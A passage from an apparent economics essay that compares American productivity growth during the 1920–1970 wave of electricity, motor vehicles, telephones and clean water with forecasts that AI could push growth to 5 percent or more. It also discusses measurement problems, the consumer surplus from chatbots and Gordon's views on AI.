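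Damron's own estimate implies a smaller effect. Electric motors' share of factory power rose by 25 percentage points in the 1920s. If every newly electrified factory had gained 9 percent, manufacturing TFP would have risen by only about 2 percent over the decade. Both results could be right if most of the gain came from new factories, or from older ones that already had electricity and were rebuilding around unit drive. Growth accounting may also attribute to electricity gains that came from better management and hiring in the same industries. The range of a quarter to a half is therefore uncertain, and its upper end looks high.

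### Trucks, tractors and roads

Karl Benz patented his motor car in Germany in 1886, but Americans had only about 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908 and introduced a moving assembly line in 1913, which made the car affordable for ordinary families. By 1930 there were nearly nine vehicles for every ten households. The assembly line worked better when power came through electric wires rather than rotating shafts. Henry Ford explained his methods openly, which helped them spread to other manufacturers in the 1920s.

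In 1930, about one vehicle in seven was a truck. A railway could carry goods cheaply between stations, but someone then had to load them into a wagon and take them the last few miles by horse. A truck could go from door to door. Trucks also let firms build factories on cheaper land away from the railway and serve a larger area from one warehouse.

Tractors replaced most of the horses and mules on American farms. Around 1920 farmers kept about 25 million of these animals and used roughly a quarter of the country's harvested cropland to feed them. By 1960 only about 3 million remained, and most of that land was growing food for people or for livestock that people ate. Tractors also let one person work more land, which helped reduce farming's share of American workers from more than a quarter in 1920 to less than 5 percent in 1970. Better seeds, fertiliser and jobs in the cities also contributed.

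Tractors spread more slowly than cars. About 4 percent of farms had one in 1920, 23 percent in 1940 and nearly half in 1950. Early models were heavy and good mainly for ploughing, so farmers still needed horses for other jobs. Lighter tractors that could work between rows of crops came in the 1920s, and rubber tyres in the 1930s. This timing fits Kendrick's figures, which show that farm TFP grew by only 14 percent in the 1920s, the least of any sector.

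Trucks and cars were of limited use without good roads. Congress began regular federal funding of roads in 1916, and in 1956 it authorised a network of about 41,000 miles of interstate highway. After the Second World War, American productivity and the stock of roads rose and fell together relative to their long-run trends. In *How Productive is Infrastructure?*, Fernald lists three possible reasons: roads may raise productivity, a more productive country may build more roads, or something else may drive both. Some earlier studies found that infrastructure was enormously productive, and others that it was useless or even harmful.

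In *Roads to Prosperity* (1999), the economist John Fernald tested whether roads raise productivity or prosperity simply pays for more roads. If roads raise productivity, faster road building should help industries that use many vehicles more than industries that use few. There is no obvious reason to expect that difference if prosperity simply pays for the roads. Fernald found that when the growth of roads changed, productivity growth changed most in the industries that relied most on vehicles.

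His results imply that road building gave productivity a large boost in the 1950s and 1960s, and that the end of this boost explains much of the slowdown after 1973. An earlier version of the work put the slowdown at 1.3 percentage points a year. But he found no sign that more roads would be unusually productive. For the years after 1973, he could not rule out that an extra road earned only a normal return, or none.

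A first highway network plausibly raises output more than a later one. The first highway between two regions opens routes between every town in one and every town in the other, while a second highway beside it mainly relieves congestion. Fernald describes the boost from the interstates as "one-time" and "unrepeatable".

His explanation of the slowdown is probably incomplete. Productivity growth also fell in Western Europe and Japan after 1973, and the completion of an American road network can hardly have caused that. Higher oil prices also hurt industries that used many vehicles, so they could account for some of the apparent effect of roads. The evidence that the interstates raised productivity is stronger than the evidence for any exact estimate of the increase.

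### Telephones and the cost of coordination

Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876, and the first commercial exchange opened in New Haven, Connecticut, two years later. An exchange lets subscribers call one another without a separate wire between each pair. Businesses were the main early customers. Only 35 percent of homes had a telephone in 1920, and the share fell during the Depression as families gave theirs up, though the share with electric light kept rising. Most homes had a telephone by 1950 and nine in ten by 1970.

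Long-distance calls were a luxury for much of this time. When the first line across the continent opened in 1915, a three-minute call from New York to San Francisco cost about 20 dollars, more than a typical factory worker earned in a week.

The telephone raised output by making it easier to coordinate work. A wholesaler could ring several suppliers in a morning, compare their prices and place an order. A factory that was short of a part could find out at once whether another had it, instead of stopping work until a letter arrived. Firms could also put their head office in a city centre and their factory somewhere cheaper. The telegraph already carried urgent messages, but it needed a trained operator at each end and was poorly suited to bargaining or sorting out a misunderstanding.

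These gains are hard to see in the productivity figures because most occurred outside the telephone industry. Economists calculate an industry's direct contribution to national TFP growth by multiplying its own TFP growth by its share of output. Suppose telephone companies produced 1 percent of national output and automatic switches, by replacing operators, raised their TFP by 5 percent a year. The companies would directly add 0.05 percentage points to national TFP growth. If a telephone also helped a furniture maker keep a smaller stock of timber, that gain would appear in the furniture industry's TFP.

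The methods that worked for electricity and roads are also difficult to apply to telephones. Damron could compare mills that had electricity with similar mills that did not, but a business without a telephone in 1930 was probably small, poor or remote, and would have been less productive anyway. The value of a telephone also depends on how many other people have one. Ten subscribers can make 45 pairs, while a hundred can make 4,950. When a new customer joins, part of the benefit goes to people who already had telephones, and comparing the new customer with a firm outside the network would miss that part.

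### Clean water and city deaths

American cities had piped water long before it was safe. Engineers in Lawrence, Massachusetts, began filtering the city's river water through sand in 1893, and Jersey City began adding chlorine to its supply in 1908. The share of Americans in towns and cities who had filtered water rose from roughly 6 percent in 1900 to about a quarter in 1910.

Before American cities filtered their drinking water, death rates were 30 percent higher there than in the countryside, according to PRB, a population research organisation. In the late nineteenth century, infant death rates were 140 percent higher in cities. Typhoid and other diseases spread through drinking water that contained sewage.

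*The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, a 2005 paper by the economists David Cutler and Grant Miller, contains the most influential estimate of how clean water affected death rates. It covers 13 large cities between 1900 and 1936. Cities began treating their water in different years, so Cutler and Miller could compare changes in death rates between cities that had started and cities that had not. Most cities treated drinking water before they treated sewage, which let them estimate the effect of each.

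They concluded that clean water caused nearly half of the fall in total death rates in these cities and three-quarters of the fall among infants. They estimated that each dollar spent on clean water brought benefits worth about 23 dollars. Environmental Protection's *Article focuses on impact of clean water* (2005) notes that this estimate excludes the gains from less illness and higher productivity. This return is therefore mainly a value placed on longer lives, which GDP does not measure.

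These estimates have not held up well, especially for infants. Cutler and Miller published an erratum correcting how they had converted their statistical results into shares of the decline. Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022), in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, then reanalyzed the data and also studied sewage treatment and bacterial standards for milk. They found that filtration reduced infant deaths by 11 to 12 percent, but none of the other measures, including chlorination, appeared to have contributed to the decline.

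Part of the disagreement comes from copying errors. In a brief for the Cato Institute, a think tank, Anderson and colleagues report that 79 of the 410 infant death counts in the original data were wrong, and that correcting them reduces the estimated effect on infants by two-thirds. The population figures used to calculate death rates also matter. NBER's *Public Health Efforts and US Mortality Transition* reports that using the Census Bureau's population estimates halves the estimated effect of filtration on total deaths.

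Cutler and Miller (2022), in a reply also titled *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts*, accepted that the data contained mistakes and that the effect on infants was smaller than they had thought. But in their revised estimate, filtration still accounts for 38 percent of the fall in total death rates, down from 43 percent. Both sides now agree that filtration saved lives and that the original infant estimate was too high, but they still disagree about how much of the overall decline filtration explains.

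### From better health to higher output

Fewer deaths do not always raise output per person. A baby who survives adds to the population at once but does not start work for 15 years or more, so output per person may fall slightly at first. A working adult who survives adds to both the population and the workforce. Better health also raises output when people miss fewer days of work, are stronger on the job or no longer have to stay home to nurse a sick child.

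Sanitation also raised output through schooling. A child who is often ill misses lessons, and a serious infection early in life can do lasting harm. *Typhoid Fever, Water Quality, and Human Capital Formation* (2016), by the economist Brian Beach and his co-authors, linked people's records in the 1900 and 1940 censuses and compared those who grew up in cities with more and less typhoid. It estimated that eliminating typhoid in early life would have added about one month of schooling and raised adult earnings by about 1 percent.

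A gain of 1 percent spread over fifty years adds only 0.02 percentage points a year to growth. Typhoid was one of several diseases that clean water prevented, so the full effect was probably larger. Even so, sanitation probably lengthened Americans' lives much more than it raised measured output per person. Growth accounting would also split its effects, counting extra working days as labour, extra schooling as education, and greater strength or concentration as TFP.

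### Why the growth cannot be divided up

No accounting divides the 2.46 percent a year among electricity, motor vehicles, telephones and sanitation. The closest attempt, by Bakker and colleagues, covers what Gordon calls the Great Inventions, the cluster of late nineteenth-century inventions behind the wave. They estimate that these technologies accounted for just under 40 percent of TFP growth in the private economy between 1899 and 1941. The technologies' contribution rose from about 0.3 percentage points a year in 1899–1909 to just over 0.8 points in 1929–1941. If gains that spilled over into other industries are included, the share for the 1930s could be as high as 55 percent.

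The rest of the growth came from many industries, at times including large ones such as construction, farming and food processing. In the published version of their study, Bakker and colleagues conclude that the Great Inventions were important, but dominated TFP growth less than the leading inventions of the British industrial revolution did. But their estimates stop in 1941, before most of the growth in the use of tractors and home telephones and before the interstate highways were built. The estimates also measure contributions to growth in TFP rather than in output per person.

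Better data would not fully separate the technologies' contributions to output, because the technologies depended on each other. A car factory in 1925 needed electric motors to run its assembly line and roads to make people want its cars. Without either, its output would have been much lower. Adding up the losses from removing each technology in turn would therefore count some output twice.

All four technologies also needed expensive networks: power lines, roads, telephone exchanges and water mains. For firms and farms, the equipment was only part of the cost, because the largest gains came after they changed how they worked. A mill owner had to move the machines, and a farmer who still kept horses for half the jobs saved much less than one who could sell them all. These extra costs help explain why the inventions of the 1870s and 1880s were still raising productivity in the 1950s.

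Gordon argues that many of these gains could happen only once. After a city has made its water safe, or a country has stopped feeding 25 million working animals, it cannot make the same gain again. Such a change permanently raises the level of output but raises the growth rate only while it is under way. If a technology makes the economy 30 percent more productive over twenty years, it adds about 1.3 percentage points a year to growth during that time and nothing afterwards.

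Fernald's work on roads is the best statistical support for Gordon's view that these gains could happen only once. But a one-time gain can take a long time to complete. Factories first gained from electricity by replacing the steam engine, then by grouping their machines, and finally by giving each machine its own motor. The gains also came at different times, which is partly why growth lasted for half a century. Factories were reorganising around electric motors in the 1920s, tractors replaced most farm horses between the 1930s and the 1950s, and most of the interstates opened after that.

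## What the measured growth rate leaves out

Clean water lengthened American lives much more than it raised output, and the growth rate of 2.46 percent a year includes only the extra output. Gordon argues that real GDP greatly understates how much life improved between 1870 and 1970. It omits benefits that have no market price, and the price indexes used to calculate it overstate inflation because they miss new and better goods. Both problems also affect how GDP measures the benefits of AI, which millions of people use without paying.

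### Benefits with no market price

According to Gordon, 22 percent of American babies died in infancy in 1890, compared with less than 1 percent after 1950. Parents cannot directly buy a lower risk of losing a child, so GDP includes only the things people paid for that helped reduce it, such as water pipes and doctors' visits.

Gordon's end date is imprecise. His count, quoted in a Books & Ideas review of his book, is 188 infant lives saved per 1,000 births between 1880 and 1950, and another 21 between 1950 and 2010. This implies that infant mortality was still above 2 percent in 1950. The actual rate was about 3 percent, and it didn't fall below 1 percent until the late 1980s. But his main point still holds, because nine-tenths of the improvement between 1880 and 2010 came before 1950.

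GDP captures only part of the gain from indoor plumbing. It counts the installation of a bathroom and, later, the higher rent the house can earn. But it excludes unpaid housework, so it leaves out the hours families saved by no longer carrying water. Nearly half of American homes still lacked full plumbing in 1940, so much of this gain came during the 1920 to 1970 wave.

Work also became less unpleasant. *Great Data, Disappointing Economics*, the Cato Institute's review of Gordon's book, quotes his ratio of disagreeable jobs to non-routine cognitive jobs, such as management and the professions. The ratio fell from 7.9 in 1870 to 2.1 in 1940 and 0.1 in 2010. Measured growth leaves this improvement out because a ton of coal adds the same amount to GDP whether a miner digs it by hand or from the cab of a machine.

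Leaving out unpaid work can also make growth look too fast. When families stopped sewing their own clothes and bought them from factories, GDP rose by the full price of the new clothes because it had never counted the value of the homemade ones. For Gordon to be right, the gains that GDP omits must be larger than this overstatement, and the fall in infant deaths alone makes that likely.

### The price of light

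Statisticians calculate real growth by subtracting the growth of prices from the growth of spending. Suppose spending on lamps rises by 5 percent and the price index for lamps rises by 3 percent. Real spending on lamps then appears to grow by 2 percent. If the lamps also improved, so that the price for a given quality rose by only 1 percent, the true growth in real spending is 4 percent.

Gordon concludes that mismeasurement was worse before 1970 than after it. The American consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the prices that households pay, did not cover cars before 1936, so it missed the years when Ford cut the price of a Model T by about two-thirds. After the Second World War, the CPI carefully measured changes in car quality, including the value of anti-pollution devices. Statisticians later introduced hedonic price indexes for computers, which estimate what buyers pay for features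 such as speed and memory and count improvements in those features as a fall in price.

Lighting shows how large such errors can be. A traditional index tracks the prices of what people buy to light their homes, such as candles, lamp oil and electricity. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, estimated the price of the light itself. If electricity stays at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour while new bulbs give four times as much light from the same power, an index of electricity prices shows no change, even though light has become 75 percent cheaper. Bulbs became roughly four times as efficient between Edison's carbon filaments of the 1880s and the tungsten filaments of the 1930s.

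Nordhaus found that traditional indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century. His data, republished in Our World in Data's *The productivity of labor in producing light* (2018), run from 1800 to 1992. Over those 192 years, the error averages 3.6 to 3.9 percentage points a year.

The error in the measured price of light affects GDP growth only in proportion to lighting's share of spending. If that share is 1 percent, correcting the price adds only about 0.04 points a year to total growth. The correction becomes large only if many other goods have similar errors, and light is an extreme case. A haircut, for example, has changed much less. The error also varies over time. Ordinary household bulbs gave hardly more light per watt in 1970 than in the 1930s, so for much of the wave the price of electricity was a fair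 guide to the price of light from these bulbs.

### Putting a value on longer lives and shorter hours

Many workers accept a more dangerous job only if it pays more, and economists use these choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 workers wants an extra 900 dollars a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they want 9 million dollars for one expected death. *Health, Wealth, and Welfare* (Finance & Development, 2004) uses the term "full income" for GDP plus the value of longer lives.

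Crafts used this approach to recalculate American growth. He set the value of a statistical life at 9.2 million dollars in 2012, or 178.8 times GDP per person, and applied the same multiple to earlier years. For each period he took the fall in death rates at each age, averaged it across the population, and multiplied it by that value. One fewer death a year per 1,000 people is worth 0.001 × 178.8, or about 18 percent of GDP per person. He then added the gain to income in the last year of the period to get a new growth rate.

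According to Gordon, this calculation triples growth per person in both 1900–1929 and 1929–1950. Crafts's conventional figure for 1900–1929 is 1.65 percent a year, so the adjusted rate would be about 5 percent. Growth in 1929–1950 was about 2.4 percent a year by official figures, which would become about 7 percent.

Crafts values shorter hours in a similar way. He values each hour of work given up at what the worker could have earned in it, which he sets at 0.7 times GDP per hour. This raises growth in 1929–1950 further. By Gordon's figures, Americans in 1970 would have had to work about 20 percent more to match the hours per person of 1920. Under Crafts's rule, that free time was worth about 14 percent of GDP per person, which adds nearly 0.3 points a year to growth over the fifty years. Crafts calls his method conservative because it assumes that people got no better at enjoying an hour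 of leisure.

The adjustment for health is far larger and depends on some debatable choices. The multiple of 178.8 comes from modern evidence, so if people in 1900 were willing to give up a smaller share of their much lower incomes for safety, the true gain was smaller. The length of the periods also affects the result, because Crafts restarts the calculation in each period, and two short periods then produce more total growth than one long period with the same fall in deaths. This may partly explain why Gordon's book, which uses an earlier version of the method for 1900–1950 as a whole, only doubles growth, from 2.05 to 4.20 percent.

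The same rule gives a rough estimate for 1920–1970. The age-adjusted death rate fell from about 14 per 1,000 to about 7, a gain worth about 1.3 times the GDP per person of 1970. Including both this gain and the shorter hours raises growth from 2.46 to about 4.2 percent a year.

Western Europe shows a similar pattern. The economic historian Daniel Gallardo Albarrán found that British welfare grew almost three times as fast as income per person between 1913 and 1950, according to Scientia's *Health and Wealth in the 20th Century*. British life expectancy rose by 16 years over the period, and people worked almost 200 fewer hours a year. His measure also counts lower inequality as a gain, so it is not directly comparable with Crafts's.

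Such adjustments also widen the gap between the wave and later decades. American life expectancy rose by 0.32 years per calendar year between 1890 and 1950, but only 0.15 between 1950 and 1998. Gordon (2016), in *American Growth Has Slowed Down. Get Used to It*, concludes that counting clean water and lower mortality makes the middle of the century an even more extreme outlier. But the adjusted figures reflect everything that happened in those years, and the dispute over water filtration shows how hard it is to attribute longer lives to particular technologies.

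### What AI is worth to its users

A chatbot subscription adds to GDP, but free use adds nothing directly. If a free chatbot replaces a paid tutor, measured output can even fall although the pupil still gets help. The opposite happened with clothing, when work moved from the home into the market and began to count in GDP. If a subscription stays at 20 dollars a month while the model behind it improves, the improvement won't count as growth if the price index treats it as the same service. When a business uses AI, the benefit reaches GDP once the business produces more or better goods, provided that statisticians measure the improvement.

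*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated the benefit to American users of tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. Three-quarters of the users in the 2026 survey had no paid subscription. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all such tools for one month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from seven amounts between 1 and 500 dollars. The share of people who refuse at each amount gives a demand curve, and the area under the curve is the average value per user. *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being* (Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis, 2018) had explored this method for other digital goods.

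The result is an estimate of consumer surplus, the difference between what a service is worth to its users and what they pay for it. The yearly total is the average monthly value times the number of users times 12.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the survey | 1,491 | 1,908 |
| Average value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
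| American users | 99 million | 115 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Nguyen's updated estimates, on the web page *What is generative AI worth?*, put the consumer surplus from generative AI at 183 billion dollars in July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly. Collis and Brynjolfsson had earlier estimated the surplus at 97 billion dollars for 2024, a figure quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics calculated in *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025) that this was about 0.33 percent of American GDP.

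These totals depend heavily on a minority of users. Half would give up the tools for a month for less than 12 dollars, while 12 percent refused 500 dollars. The calculation ignores any value above 500 dollars, and this cap largely determines the average because the demand curve falls so slowly at that end. Raising the cap to 1,000 dollars would increase the average by about 60 percent, based on a curve that fits the published average and median.

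The question was also hypothetical, and people do not always act on the values they state. Nearly half of the users had AI tools for work, so some may value a chatbot because it helps them earn more. GDP may already include that gain. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that people's preferences may adapt to a product or result from manipulation. A user dependent on a chatbot would demand a high price to give it up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out harms such as digital addiction and the loss of expertise.

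The surplus also has to grow quickly to affect a growth rate. It rose by 67 billion dollars in the year to July 2026, or about 0.2 percent of GDP, so counting it would raise that year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points. To lift growth from 2 to 5 percent, it would have to rise by roughly 900 billion dollars in the first year, and by more each year after that as the economy expanded.

Anyone who counts the free benefits of AI should also count those of older digital goods, which would raise the growth rate of the years before AI. In a presentation on measuring such benefits, Collis estimates that Facebook would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth between 2004 and 2017, and improvements in smartphones 0.63 points. AI's 0.2 points are more than Facebook's contribution but much less than that of smartphones.

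### Time that AI saves

In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) studied more than 200,000 American households between 2021 and 2024. They found that households that adopted ChatGPT spent more time on online leisure and no less on productive online tasks, such as education and looking for a job. According to SIEPR, the Stanford economics institute where Blank is a fellow, the results imply that AI made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at these tasks. But this gain is inferred, because browsing records show where people spent their time and little about how much they achieved. The data also exclude smartphones, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

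Suh and Oh (2026) found in a representative survey of Korean workers that 51.8 percent used generative AI in their jobs and that it cut working time by 3.8 percent. But workers who saved more time hardly produced more, because they mostly spent the saved time on leisure during the working day. During the 1920–1970 wave, people took more leisure by working a shorter week, which reduced recorded hours and raised output per hour. Finishing a task early and resting at work changes neither recorded hours nor output.

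If the Korean figure held for all American workers, the saved time would be worth about 2.7 percent of GDP under Crafts's rule (0.7 × 3.8), several times the consumer surplus from chatbots. Like other one-time gains, this would add to growth only while the savings were increasing. Employers may also fill some of the saved time with more work, and the gain would then start to appear in GDP.

### Comparing measured growth with measured growth

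The 5 percent threshold is about twice the wave's measured growth, so the fair test for AI is also measured GDP per person. If unpriced benefits are counted for AI, they should be counted for the wave too. A rough estimate that includes them puts growth in 1920–1970 at 4.2 percent a year, and doubling that would raise the threshold to more than 8 percent.

Welfare could rise quickly even if measured growth stayed slow. Suppose AI helped medicine reduce American death rates by 2 per 1,000 over ten years, a little over a fifth of the present rate. Under Crafts's rule, this would be worth about 36 percent of income, or 3 percentage points of growth a year. If measured growth stayed at 2 percent, welfare would grow by about 5 percent a year, faster than the estimate for the 1920 to 1970 wave. GDP per person might fall slightly, since most of the people saved would be past working age.

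The comparison favours AI in one respect, because Crafts's rule gives the same value to every death avoided. Many of the people saved in the early twentieth century were babies who then lived another sixty or seventy years. Most Americans who die today are old, so preventing their deaths would usually add far fewer years of life. Counting years of life instead of deaths would make the 1920 to 1970 wave look larger and a medical breakthrough from AI look smaller, unless the breakthrough also slowed ageing.

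## The argument that AI would have to outdo the whole wave

If measured growth is the test, 5 percent a year per person is about twice the pace of 1920 to 1970. Several writers build an argument against fast AI growth on comparisons of this kind. Written out in steps, it goes:

1. The largest wave of new technology on record came with growth of about 2.5 percent a year per person.
2. Growth of 5 percent is twice as fast.
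3. The growth rate shows how far a technology has transformed production.
4. So anyone who forecasts more than 5 percent from AI is forecasting a transformation larger than electricity, motor vehicles, telephones and sanitation together.

Few people state the third step, and it needs correcting because the total change also depends on how long the growth lasts. Growth of 5 percent a year takes 25 years to match the whole wave, so someone who forecasts it for a single decade is predicting a faster but smaller transformation.

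Arjun Ramani, an economics journalist, and Zhengdong Wang, an AI researcher, make a careful version of the argument in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in The Gradient. They point out that trend growth per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3 percent a year, even with the arrival of steam, electricity, modern medicine and computers. They treat this as a baseline that only strong evidence should shift, though they do not say that faster growth is impossible.

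In *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?*, a post on Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen responds to a forecast that American growth would reach 20 percent or more within ten years. He points to the half-century after 1870, which ends where Gordon's wave begins. He says people woke up in a different world, yet he knows of no extreme growth figures for those years. He suspects that the statistics missed much of the change. If so, the low figures are poor evidence that the change was small, but they are still a fair guide to what the same kind of statistics would record for AI.

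American growth slumped after the 1960s. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, imagines an economist at the end of that decade, to whom a prediction that growth in the leading economies would double might have sounded reasonable. Education was spreading, world population was growing at close to its fastest rate ever, and engineers were using computers to design better computers.

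Gordon made his own version of the argument in reply to the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who had predicted that new technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had since the American Civil War. Gordon takes the foreseeable future to be 50 years. Productivity had grown by roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, which made it about 19 times as high, and matching that increase in 50 years would take growth of 6 percent a year. Gordon compares the total change over each period, so his version does not confuse a faster change with a larger one.

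### What Gordon expects from AI

In 2018 Gordon expected AI to replace jobs in a "steady, evolutionary way". His examples were telephone menus that recognise speech and Amazon's book recommendations, both of which had existed for years without visibly affecting productivity. He also often looked for robots in shops, hotels and hospitals, and never found one. These examples all predate the chatbots of the 2020s, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

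He still held this view in March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he says of AI in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). He expects AI to raise productivity, but doubts that it can automate a large enough share of tasks to make much difference to the whole economy. He argues that smartphones and apps were minor compared with replacing horses with trucks and trains with aeroplanes.

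A later Philenews article, *Το μέλλον της εργασίας με A*, reports a bolder forecast from Gordon, who now expects AI to transform or eliminate about a third of American white-collar jobs within five years. In 2018 he ridiculed the economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne for predicting that 47 percent of American jobs would disappear in twenty years. The two positions are compatible if most of the affected jobs change rather than disappear, or if new work replaces them. Gordon mentions the spreadsheet program Excel, which eliminated many bookkeeping jobs in the 1980s before creating better-paid ones for financial analysts.

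Gordon has also bet Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, 400 dollars that output per hour in American private business outside farming will not grow by more than 1.8 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. In Geek Way's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson's business partner Andrew McAfee writes that Gordon reasoned that the rate had been only 1.1 percent in the 2010s and would have to rise by more than 60 percent for Brynjolfsson to win.

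Brynjolfsson was ahead in early 2025, but he could win the bet without being right about AI. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes older than generative AI. The bet's threshold of 1.8 percent is also far below 5 percent, so even if Brynjolfsson wins, growth per person could be slower than it was during the wave.

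### How much innovation 5 percent would take

Growth accounting makes the comparison more exact. In the simplest estimate, where hours per person stay steady and education adds nothing, TFP must grow by roughly 3.5 percent a year for output per person to grow by 5 percent. If hours per person instead fall by 0.4 percent a year, about as fast as they did during the wave, output per hour must grow by 5.4 percent a year.

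Capital supplies part of this. If the stock of equipment and buildings grows in step with output, capital per hour also rises by 5.4 percent a year, and with a capital share of 0.3 it contributes 0.3 × 5.4, or 1.62 points. Let education add another 0.2 points. TFP has to supply the rest:

5.4 − 1.62 − 0.2 = 3.58 percent a year

The same steps give the TFP growth that other rates would need. All figures are in percent per year.

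| Growth per person | Growth of output per hour | Part from capital | Part from education | TFP growth needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.46 | 2.86 | 0.86 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 5.4 | 1.62 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 10.4 | 3.12 | 0.2 | 7.1 |
| 15 | 15.4 | 4.62 | 0.2 | 10.6 |
| 30 | 30.4 | 9.12 | 0.2 | 21.1 |

Gordon estimates that TFP grew 1.89 percent a year in 1920–1970, close to the 1.8 percent in the first row. For the economy to grow 5 percent a year per person, TFP would have to grow about 1.9 times as fast. It would have to grow more than five times as fast for 15 percent growth, and about eleven times as fast for 30 percent.

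The allowance for education is, if anything, generous. Gordon cites estimates that education added 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–1980 and 0.26 points in 1980–2005, and a projection that it would add 0.10 points in 2014–2024. The share of Americans who had finished high school grew by 3.3 percent a year between 1915 and 1980 but by only 0.2 percent a year after that, because most people had already finished high school.

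The assumption about capital is demanding, because with the population growing by 0.3 percent a year, the capital stock would have to grow by about 5.3 percent a year. On Gordon's figures for American business, net investment (what is left after replacing worn-out equipment) added 3.45 percent a year to the capital stock in 1950–1986 and only 1.5 percent in 2010–2015. Gordon thinks firms invested so little partly because growth was slow, so faster growth would probably raise investment.

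The result depends mostly on the capital share. If machines took over enough work to raise the share from 0.3 to 0.6, capital growing at the same rate as output would contribute more than 3 points a year. Growth of 5 percent per person would then need TFP growth of only about 2 percent, barely more than during the wave. A share of 0.6 would be far above the long-standing level of about a third. Still, 5 percent growth requires twice the wave's rate of innovation only if people and machines continue to divide the work roughly as they do now.

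### Whether the wave raised growth or kept it going

American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since 1870. The economist Charles Jones emphasises this in a 2026 article for the Journal of Economic Perspectives. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the journal's managing editor, Timothy Taylor, quotes his list of inventions from that period: electric light, the internal combustion engine, aeroplanes, antibiotics, transistors, personal computers and the internet. Several of these technologies made research more productive. Jones concludes that none of them appears to have changed the long-run growth rate.

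Taylor suggests that the whole run of inventions may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2 percent. If so, 5 percent would be harder to reach, because some of AI's effect would go into replacing growth that older technologies no longer supply. AI could raise productivity as much as electricity did and still leave the growth rate unchanged. There is some evidence that progress is getting harder. Gordon cites a finding that doubling the density of computer chips every two years takes 15 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s.

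The steady trend also makes it hard to say how much growth the wave caused. Growth of 2.46 percent is only about half a point above the trend. If the wave caused only that half-point, AI would have to add about six times as much to raise growth from 2 to 5 percent. But if growth would have been close to zero without the wave, then the wave caused nearly all of the 2.46 percent, and AI would have to outdo it by much less.

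Both readings are extreme, and Bakker and colleagues' figures suggest something in between. They estimate that the Great Inventions added 0.8 to 1 point a year to TFP growth in 1929–1941. With the investment that follows innovation included, the contribution to growth in output per hour was 1.1 to 1.5 points a year. If everything apart from AI keeps supplying today's 2 percent, AI has to add three points to reach 5 percent, or two to three times what the Great Inventions added in their best measured period. Later gains from highways and tractors could change the ratio.

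Krugman (2026) goes further in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, saying that radical new technologies did not drive the great productivity boom after the Second World War. This directly challenges the argument's first step, since more than half of Gordon's fifty years fall after 1940. If Krugman is right, the famous inventions were less powerful than the comparison implies, and AI would have to beat them by more. But growth could then also be fast without one dominant technology, as long as many industries were improving at once, and an economy with AI could get some of its growth that way.

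### Countries that grew faster by catching up

Nobody who says that growth has never exceeded 3 percent can mean growth everywhere. Harford names China, Japan and South Korea as countries that had long stretches of growth at around 7 percent. Gordon compares output per hour in three rich regions, in percent per year:

| | United States | Western Europe | Developed East Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–1970 | 2.61 | 4.76 | 6.71 |
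| 1970–1996 | 1.50 | 2.73 | 3.47 |
| 1996–2006 | 2.38 | 1.50 | 2.47 |
| 2006–2016 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 1.45 |

Developed East Asia here means Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore. Gordon attributes the fast growth in Asia and Europe from 1950 to 1970 to postwar rebuilding and the late adoption of inventions that had already transformed the United States. Growth slowed in every later period, as one would expect if there were fewer inventions left to copy.

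Catch-up growth in East Asia weakens the claim that the wave "came with" 2.5 percent growth. East Asia adopted many of the same technologies, and its output per hour rose about 3.7-fold in the twenty years after 1950, nearly as much as the fourfold rise that took the United States fifty years. People could therefore put electricity and motor vehicles to work faster than Americans did. Americans had to wait for someone to invent the better motor or the lighter tractor, and firms had to discover for themselves how to lay out an electric factory.

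Since East Asia absorbed change that quickly, the harder problem for AI is supplying new methods. If AI produced useful methods much faster than firms could adopt them, the United States would have a backlog, a little like South Korea's in 1960. But American firms reorganising around AI have no richer country to copy, whereas South Korea could see that the methods worked elsewhere and could often buy the machines ready-made.

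### Ten thousand years of accelerating growth

The longest record of growth, however, shows it speeding up. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson compares the 150 years of steady growth with estimates of world output over the last 10,000 years. Growth of world output took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. Simple curves fitted to these figures give very strange forecasts, and one fitted by his colleague David Roodman reaches infinite output by 2047.

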